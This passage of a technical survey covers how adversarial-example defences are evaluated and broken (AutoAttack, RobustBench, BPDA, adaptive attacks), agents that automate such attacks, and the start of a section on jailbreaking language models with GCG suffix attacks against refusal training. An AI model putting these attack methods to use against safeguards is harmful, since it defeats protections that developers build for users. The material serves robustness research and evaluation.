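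FAB and Square Attack are there because they work differently. FAB minimises the size of the perturbation instead of maximising a loss, and Square Attack still works when the gradients are useless. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models under each attack, at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
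|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

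The cross-entropy attack failed almost completely on the third model, FAB had no effect on the fourth, and Square Attack missed most of the vulnerable images on the fifth. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most reliable of the four. On every model tested, it came within 12 percentage points of the best single attack, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

### The test on published defences

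Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and for that one AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 models and more than 30 points below for eight of them, including a classifier of handwritten digits that fell from 64.25% to zero.

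The test also changed which defences looked best. Five CIFAR-10 models had reported robust accuracies of 57% to 69% but scored only 27% to 37% in the test, below the 44.0% of ordinary PGD adversarial training. This is strong evidence that the original tests were poor, because Croce and Hein's attacks succeeded without being adapted to any of these defences. The sample may make published defences look more robust than they are, since some research groups did not reply or could not supply their models.

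Defences that draw random numbers at prediction time need a separate version of the suite. At each step, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the model. This version leaves out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the border between two classes that a small random variation can undo them. In nine tests of randomised defences, robust accuracy was always lower than reported. The difference was more than 10 points in seven of them, including one model that went from 47.6% to 9.9%.

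### What RobustBench accepts

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of the public leaderboard from earlier sections. The leaderboard ranks models separately for each dataset and norm, using the budgets already given for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet test uses a fixed set of 5,000 images to save time. Other rankings cover common corruptions, which involve no attacker, and score models by their average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity.

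The team runs AutoAttack itself and normally requires a public paper and the trained weights. Repeating the test with four random seeds changed robust accuracy by about 0.02 points, so the attack's randomness hardly affects the score. One CIFAR-10 model with 62.8% robust accuracy took 11.8 hours to test on a single GPU.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the input, make gradient attacks useless.
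- Models with random predictions can give different answers to the same image, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image make it very expensive or difficult to compute a gradient through the whole defence.

Researchers can test such defences, but only with attacks designed for each one. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules could discourage work on these defences, and say they will relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist. DiffPure does not qualify for the leaderboard because it adds fresh noise to every image, so its absence is not evidence that it is weak.

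### The warning flag and the two accuracy columns

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness for models that meet the rules. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks. This suggested that the gradients were misleading, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, which reduced robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

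They then added a warning flag to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. The leaderboard shows the flag in a column headed "AA eval. potentially unreliable".

Two other columns give robust accuracy. "AutoAttack" is the score from the standard suite, and "best known" is the lowest score from any evaluation the team has accepted, including AutoAttack. Since both are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, the lower one is always the better estimate, and RobustBench ranks models by it. A model with 75.3% under "AutoAttack" and 73.1% under "best known" therefore ranks second, behind one with 73.7% under both.

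In April 2026, the two columns differed for 16 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. The difference was less than 0.4 points for 12 of these. The other four scored 2 to 11 points lower under other attacks, and only two of them had the warning flag. About a third of all entries had "Unknown" in the flag column. A missing flag is therefore weak reassurance. The columns may also agree only because nobody has published a stronger attack on that model.

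### Checking that the attacks work

A standard suite does not replace checks on the attack itself. Those recommended by Carlini and colleagues mostly rely on a simple rule, that giving an attacker more options should never help the defender. An evaluator can go through them in this order:

1. Double the number of PGD steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not finished, so double again. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps.
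2. Compare PGD with a one-step attack such as FGSM. PGD should fool the model on more images.
3. Raise the budget. Accuracy should fall, and it should reach zero when the budget is unlimited.
4. Run an attack that uses no gradients, and another that transfers examples from a similar model. Both should do worse than the white-box attack. If they succeed on images where it failed, look for what those images have in common.
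5. On about a hundred images, try a few hundred thousand random perturbations each. If any of them succeeds where the attack failed, the attack needs work.
6. Switch off the defence and attack what remains. If the model still seems robust, something other than the defence is blocking the attack.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically. Completely ineffective defences can probably pass every item, and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

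*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test, which modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples are known to exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses them, its failure to find any in the original model can't support a claim that there are none. The paper estimates that this test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

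### Six indicators of attack failure

The checks show that something is wrong but not always what. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore looked inside the attack while it ran. They defined six indicators, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | Replace the faulty component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients |
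| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
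| Transfer failure | The example fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on about ten images before the main attack, because either of the problems they detect would make the full run useless. The evaluator checks the next three after the attack. If none of them finds a problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget on about ten images.

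Silent success is an ordinary programming fault, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. An equally basic error is running PGD for too few steps. The test of ADP, one of the ensembles discussed earlier, used only 10. With 100 steps, ADP's accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

Pintor and colleagues repaired the attacks on seven defences in this way, using 100 images for each. The defences' reported accuracies had ranged from 32% to 95%, and the repaired attacks reduced them all to 9% or less. None of the indicators fired on either of the two control models, one undefended and the other adversarially trained. Auto-PGD alone was not always enough. Against a defence that compresses images, examples transferred from the undefended network left accuracy at 51% or more, but the repaired attack reduced it to about 1%.

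Pintor and colleagues' results on six other robust models are less convincing. They called the evaluations unreliable because Auto-PGD with an unlimited budget failed on some images for every model. But an attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still search well within 8/255 of it. RobustBench has listed one of the six at 59.53% in both of its robust accuracy columns. For models like this, the last indicator is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't prove that the score is much too high.

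### Diagnosing a results table

Suppose a team reports the first column of results below for a new CIFAR-10 defence. These figures are invented:

| Test | First run | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88% | 88% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 55% | 42% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 63% | 21% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 54% | 9% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 8/255 | 49% | 9% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 16/255 | 57% | 1% |
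| PGD, 100 steps, no limit | 31% | 0% |
| Square Attack, 8/255 | 38% | 38% |

The team claims a robust accuracy of 49%, but this is too high because the table shows only 38% under Square Attack. The first run also fails several checks. One step of FGSM beats ten steps of PGD, and going from 100 to 200 steps lowers accuracy by another five points. Accuracy rises from 54% to 57% when the perturbation budget doubles. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD still fails on 31% of images.

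The gradients are probably erratic. They cannot be zero everywhere, because PGD fools the model on many images. To test whether they are erratic, the team moves each of ten images by a tiny random amount and finds that the loss changes by 40% on average, which triggers the indicator for unstable predictions. The team then averages the gradient over many nearby points at each step, which gives the results in the second column.

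PGD now lowers accuracy more than FGSM or Square Attack does, doubling its steps doesn't change the result, and accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation size is unlimited. The team should report robust accuracy of at most 9%. If Square Attack succeeds on any of the images that PGD still misses, accuracy against the two attacks combined is below 9%.

### Shortcuts that make scores incomparable

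A full run of AutoAttack is slow, so evaluators may want to skip some of its attacks. Leaving out attacks can only raise the measured robust accuracy, and the size of the increase depends on the model. On CIFAR-10, stopping after the first attack would add 0.7 points for PGD adversarial training and 35 points for adversarial interpolation, so no standard correction can account for the missing attacks.

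Testing on fewer images can make the score too high or too low. If a model's robust accuracy is about 70%, a random sample of 2,500 of the 10,000 images gives a score within about 1.6 points of the full result 95% of the time. The gap between third and fifth place on RobustBench in April 2026 was only 0.9 points, so a shortened test can't establish a new record, though it can still rule out a bad defence.

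Results from a different evaluation procedure are also harder to compare, even if the procedure is more demanding. The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* classifies images by their distance from typical examples of each class, which it calculates partly from the current batch. Small changes to the input can make this calculation jump suddenly, so the paper warns that standard gradient attacks would overestimate the defence's robustness. It therefore attacks several substitute models as well as running AutoAttack. This is a sensible precaution, but an image's result may also depend on the other images in its batch, unlike with an ordinary classifier.

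### From small images to deployed systems

Croce and colleagues say that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. The benchmark's threat model is realistic when an attacker can submit a digital image directly, for example to get past an ad blocker. Attacks on physical objects usually involve more than small changes to pixels. The leaderboard also assumes full access to the model, whereas a real attacker may have only a limited number of queries.

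Still, Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on images from other sources. This correlation may exist partly because the more robust models often had higher clean accuracy too.

A single score also leaves out properties that matter in use. Robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer under ℓ∞ attacks. Most ℓ∞-robust models were underconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. A system that passes uncertain images to a person would send far too many unless the developer adjusted the confidence scores first.

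Robustness may also conflict with privacy. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct training images from face-recognition networks. When they reversed adversarial training to make a network rely on fragile patterns, the attacks' success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the network became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues had found no strong link between robustness and privacy on CIFAR-10, but they tested only whether an attacker could tell that an image was in the training data. Developers of face-recognition systems would need to test for reconstruction separately, because choosing the most robust model could make the training faces easier to recover.

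## Attacking a defence with knowledge of how it works

A fixed attack suite such as AutoAttack tries to increase the same few losses against every model. This works only if a higher loss means the model is closer to a mistake and the gradient shows how to increase the loss. A defence can break either condition and still have adversarial examples. Evaluators therefore also need adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it within the limits of the threat model.

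Suppose a defence has a separate detector for each class and picks the class whose detector scores highest. For a cat image, the scores are 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog". An attack that maximises the highest wrong score could add 2 to all three. Its loss would rise from 1 to 3, but the answer would still be "cat". A better loss is the score for "dog" minus the highest other score, which stays at −3 until "dog" gains on "cat".

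*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that the original test of asymmetrical adversarial training, a published defence, did not use a consistent loss. A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack that used a consistent loss and targeted each wrong class in turn reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

The paper also argues that no fixed suite of attacks can be enough, because for any attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the thirteen defences the paper examined. AutoAttack succeeded only partly against two of them, while attacks designed for those two defences broke them completely. AutoAttack also can't be used directly on a defence that rejects suspicious images instead of classifying them.

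### A procedure for image classifiers

An evaluator can build an adaptive attack in five steps:

1. Read the code and find the component that is supposed to provide the robustness. Switching components off one at a time helps to identify it.
2. Work out what the attacker needs from the whole system, including any detector, and choose a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to that.
3. Compute the gradient through every component. Replace any component that has no useful gradient with an approximation, and average over random draws if the defence is random.
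4. If the gradient is still poor, make the adversarial examples on a copy of the model without the troublesome component and transfer them.
5. Save the finished images. Check with a separate program that they are within the budget and that they fool the original defence.

The attack should stay as close as possible to ordinary PGD, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails.

A good example of step 1 is a defence that combined three networks and computed each class score from four terms. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* compared the terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. The full CIFAR-10 defence also had a detector and used features from an ordinary pretrained network. An attack that made an image's features match those of an image from another class fooled both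 the classifier and the detector every time.

Step 2 matters most for detectors. *The Odds are Odd* describes a defence that classifies noisy copies of each image and rejects the image if its logits shift suspiciously. PGD examples stand out because the model is too confident about them. Carlini and Wagner's attack has the opposite problem because it stops just past the border between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer. The paper reports that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

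The adaptive attack instead copies the logits of a real image. If z(x) is the list of logits for image x, and xₜ is an unaltered image from another class, PGD looks for the x′ within the budget that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

The attacked image then gets about the same confidence as a normal image of the wrong class. The simpler version of the detector caught 17% of these attacks, and it caught none once the evaluators also averaged over the noise. The developers had tried averaging too, but with the usual PGD loss, which still produced overconfident predictions.

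### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for components that have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence first processes the image with a function g, such as compression or rounding, and then classifies the result with a network f. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat g as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient:

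∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), at z = g(x)

The attacker still runs the real g in the forward pass, and so computes the network's gradient at the image the network receives.

Suppose g rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10. A red value of 120 stays at 120, and so does anything slightly above or below it, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA computes the network's gradient for the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded value. If the gradient is positive and each step is 2, the value goes to 122, 124 and then 126. The network still receives 120 after the first two steps, but 126 rounds to 130. The attacker has changed the value by 6, within the budget of 8, and the network's input has changed by 10.

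This example also shows why BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Using the approximation in the forward pass too would be simpler, but Athalye and colleagues found that doing so made the attack either useless or many times less effective.

The approximation can also be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they attacked, writes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 when the value passes that digit's level, so the attack replaces the jump with a gradual ramp in the backward pass.

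The same technique still works on recent systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents on pages from a web shop. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack, which used BPDA for the compression and averaged over two noise draws per step, reduced these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test was small, but the 95% intervals for the two attacks do not overlap.

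BPDA works only if the approximation is reasonable. A defence called *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* rejects an image if noise changes its predictions too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its class. Its developers attacked it using a loss with four terms, which included BPDA approximations of the second test and was probably too complicated to optimise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* did not use the gradient of this test. It made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line back to the original image for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the attacked images.

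### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the ICLR machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal guarantee. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. They broke six of these completely and one partly:

| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy after attack |
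|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Writes colours as ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Activation pruning | Switches off random units | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects images with unusual neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
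| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on attacks against the current model | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

Only the claims for the two forms of adversarial training held up under attack. The figure for cascade adversarial training is for a perturbation budget of just 0.015, about half the usual one, but its developers had claimed only 16%.

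The other seven failed for three reasons. Some had components with no gradient or a wrong one, some gave a different gradient on every run, and some repeated a computation so many times that the gradient vanished or exploded. PixelDefend was in the last group. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack on the whole defence as too difficult and computationally demanding. BPDA bypassed the long computation and reduced accuracy to 9%.

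Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the search for the closest image is imperfect and disrupts some of these examples, so their second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining robustness therefore comes from errors in the search rather than from the idea behind the defence.

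### Thirteen defences from 2020

Hardly any new defence came with an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested whether this had solved the problem, using thirteen defences from leading conferences, and found weaknesses in all of them. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed the results.

The table covers the six defences for which the paper gives comparable accuracies on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. Two of them appear in two versions:

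| Defence | Original attack | New attack | Fault in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.2% | Followed gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | Used a loss that didn't suit the model |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Computed gradients through unstable arithmetic |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged failed perturbations instead of gradients |
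| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Did not average over the randomness |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical training, separate classifier | 30% | 11% | Wasted the budget on irrelevant detectors |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors only | 55% | 37% | Used an inconsistent loss |

The Max-Mahalanobis defence gives each class a fixed point and assigns an image to the class whose point is closest to the image's features. The usual attack turns the distances into logits and raises the cross-entropy loss. But the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the loss was hard to optimise. Rescaling the logits lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, which should not happen if the attack works properly. Directly minimising the distance to each wrong class's point lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

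Mixup inference blends each image with several others before classifying it. To test it, its developers computed several perturbations separately and averaged them, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. When the evaluators included the blending in the attack, accuracy was 43.9%, hardly better than the 42.5% the same model achieved without blending.

Defences against changes other than small shifts in pixel brightness had the same problem. One defence reportedly kept more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. A standard attack run through the whole defence needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended model. Another defence, meant to detect altered speech recordings, raised the median change an attacker needed from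 41 to just 46 on a scale of 65,536.

None of this required new techniques. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. An "adaptive attack" section in a paper is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it explains why that attack should work on that defence.

Adding a new defence to adversarial training also repeatedly made models less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, below the roughly 50% of adversarial training alone. ME-Net combined with adversarial training scored 32%, while the same network with only adversarial training scored over 40%. The extra component probably weakens the attack used in training, so the model trains on poor adversarial examples and never learns to resist better ones.

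### k-winners-take-all

K-winners-take-all is designed to mask its gradients. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest outputs, here the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss stays roughly level, jumps, and levels off again within a 0.1% change to the image. PGD follows the slope of one level stretch, which doesn't predict how the loss will change at the next jump.

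The developers had also tried examples transferred from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that even the best transfer attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

The new attack estimated the average slope of the loss over a wider area around the image. At each of 100 steps, it used 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation as large as the budget. Averaging over an area of this size mostly cancels out the jumps and leaves the overall trend. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

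RobustBench lists 7.4% for a different k-winners-take-all model, but this figure is probably still too high because the leaderboard does not report this attack on that model.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them together to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores.

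CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest remaining score across the layers. The final score for a class is the kth highest of the results, with k = 3 in the released code. The table shows a smaller example with three layers and k = 2:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat", original score | 6 | 5 | 1 | |
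| "Dog", original score | 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| "Cat", after both subtractions | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| "Dog", after both subtractions | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

"Cat" wins. A small change to layer 1's scores would not affect either final score, so the gradient gives an attacker no information about that layer. If the defence averaged the original scores instead, every layer would contribute to the gradient.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the developers' code. They first checked the original attack with the test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which plants adversarial examples that a working attack should find. It found only 60% of them. They then built a stronger attack in stages:

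| Attack, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the scores, then transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |
| Best result per image, including an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% |

Removing CrossMax during the attack gave the largest improvement of any single stage. Examples generated without CrossMax and then transferred to the full defence worked much better than examples generated against it directly, which shows that CrossMax had been masking gradients. On CIFAR-100, the combined attacks reduced accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%.

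These results come from only 100 images, so the sampling margin on the 10.9% is about six percentage points either way, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The developers had also reported somewhat higher robustness for larger models, some with adversarial training, but had not released them, so nobody else could attack them.

The developers had also argued that the defence worked because changing a blank image to make the model classify it as a cat produced cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, but so did this model and ME-Net, though neither was very robust. Interpretable perturbations are therefore poor evidence that a defence works.

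The first published version of the attack was wrong. It ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. A red value of 120 could move to 128 in the first stage, 136 in the second and 144 in the third. The final perturbations were ten times as large as the threat model allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake.

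Zhang and colleagues corrected their figures and changed their procedure. One program now makes and saves the adversarial examples, and a second loads them and tests them on the original defence. The second program can measure how far each example is from its original image, however the attack produced it. A failed attack only leaves the robust accuracy too high, but an attack that exceeds the perturbation budget can make a sound defence look broken, so evaluators should publish the attacked images as well as the score.

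### Two additions to adversarially trained models

The gains that developers report from adding a component to an already robust model are often small enough for a slightly better attack to erase. RobustBench gives these figures for two such additions on CIFAR-10:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |

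One defence adds a neural ODE, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation, to an existing network. The ODE was meant to settle at the same stable point even after a small change to the input. Under AutoAttack, the defended model scored almost five points higher than the base network. Evaluators then used Auto-PGD to attack the base network and tried the resulting inputs on the defended model. Combined with AutoAttack, this lowered the defended model's score to 64.20%.

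Transfer works well here because the attacker has a nearly identical model with a usable gradient. The 66.56% belongs to the leaderboard entry that appears to be the base network. If it is, the addition provided no measurable robustness beyond what the base already had from adversarial training.

Developers add the MeanSparse operation to a finished model. It replaces feature values close to their average with that average. This should remove small disturbances, but it also makes the gradient zero in that range. Adding MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' record model seemed to raise its score by 1.6 points. When evaluators ran both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA, the score fell to 73.10%, 0.6 points below the base model's.

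This result removes the evidence of a gain from MeanSparse, but it doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes the model less robust. The base model's 73.71% comes from standard AutoAttack, and the base did not face the same adaptive attack. Examples made against the MeanSparse version might fool the base on some further images, and a difference of 0.6 points is only 61 images out of 10,000. To measure a gain, evaluators would have to run all the attacks, including transferred ones, on both models and compare the results image by image.

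### Why adversarial training held up

The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model has fallen by less than two percentage points since their own 2017 test, and few other defences of that period have had such a small drop.

One reason is that the finished model is an ordinary network with no random steps, preprocessing or detector, so an attacker can compute its gradient directly. The training loop also attacks the whole model with the same kind of attack that evaluators later use. Training with a weak one-step attack can still mask a plain network's gradients, but training with PGD, using several steps and random starts, makes this much less likely.

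The original evaluation was also thorough, and its claim was modest. Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues had already run every test on the Athalye group's list of warning signs. The cascade method's score barely changed either, and its developers had tested it against a strong iterative attack from the start. A defence's score tends to hold up under later attacks if its developers have already tried hard to lower it.

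*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after six more years of defences and attacks. It says adversarial training is still robust in practice but has limits, including poor scaling with model size.

### Automating adaptive attacks

Designing an attack for every defence takes expert time, so researchers have tried giving the work to AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must return attacked images. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half of its clean accuracy.

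They built an agent that works in four steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in their first version, the number of the 51 defences that got through each step was:

| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get a one-step attack to work | 13 |
| Get PGD to work | 11 |

Most failures came before the attack. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the remedy, and finding it is the central skill in adaptive attacks. Giving the agent a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

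In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences from research papers, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the simplified defences, they broke 79% and 75%. All the agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

The success criterion makes these percentages hard to interpret. The neural ODE model has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, so an attack counts as a success only if it pushes robust accuracy below half of that, 46.9%. The attack that erased the model's apparent gain would have counted as a failure. No agent can succeed against a defence that really does keep 60% of images safe. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents can find large failures, but not whether they can replace a careful evaluation.

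These are also 2025 models, and current agents can probably do much more. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the targets were language models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* said in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. That is still a good argument against relying on a fixed suite of attacks, but it applies less to an agent that reads the code, forms a hypothesis and tests it.

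### When is an evaluation good enough?

No finite number of failed attacks proves a defence sound, because only certification can do that.

Failed attacks can be good evidence of robustness if they would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had to make this judgement about asymmetrical adversarial training, whose accuracy it reduced to 11% and 37%. The evaluators thought a much lower accuracy was unlikely because both the defence and their attack were simple, and because doubling the PGD steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one further point. They also cited the defence's interpretable images, but that reason looks weaker now that Ensemble Everything Everywhere has failed.

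Outsiders can test a defence properly only if its developers state the dataset, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, and release the code and trained weights. Four of the nine teams from 2018 had released complete code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. All thirteen teams in the 2020 study had either published their code or supplied it on request. A defence that many people have had years to attack deserves more confidence than a new one with the same score.

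The computing time an attack needs should not count as robustness. If an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one, the model is just as vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues also advise against limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps.

Developers also have to start again whenever they change the defence. If they keep adjusting it until one particular attack fails, they may have overfitted the defence to that attack, much as they can overfit a model to a test set by checking the score too often. The final evaluation therefore needs a new attack designed for the final version.

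## Adversarial training for language models

PGD makes adversarial training computationally practical for images because it finds a strong attack in about ten small steps along the gradient. The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't move a small distance from "cat" towards "dog", and has to swap, insert or delete whole tokens instead.

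A perturbation budget is also hard to define for text, because no norm captures whether two prompts make the same request. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewording can leave it unchanged. Someone who wants a harmful answer has no reason to stay close to an original wording anyway.

Another difference is that developers want to stop a language model from producing certain kinds of output, rather than from giving wrong labels as an image classifier might. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. No simple program can check whether an answer is harmful, so evaluators usually use another model to judge.

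For language models, the attack in the min-max objective searches for a prompt that makes a particular harmful answer likely, and training makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on this objective, so developers have to add something that keeps the model helpful, and evaluators have to count how many harmless requests it refuses.

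### 256,000 queries for one suffix

The usual attack in this research is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published in 2023. It appends a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and keeps changing it to make a compliant answer more likely. The gradient only roughly predicts which token swaps will help, so GCG tries many of them on the model at every step. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that one 20-token suffix takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of that length.

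Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt to attack a model with 7 billion weights on one A100 processor. At that rate, attacking 10,000 training prompts once would take 139 days, and adversarial training has to repeat the attacks as the weights change. An earlier team trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts instead, but got poor results for the same reason that training on stored attacks fails with images.

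### R2D2 keeps a pool of attacks

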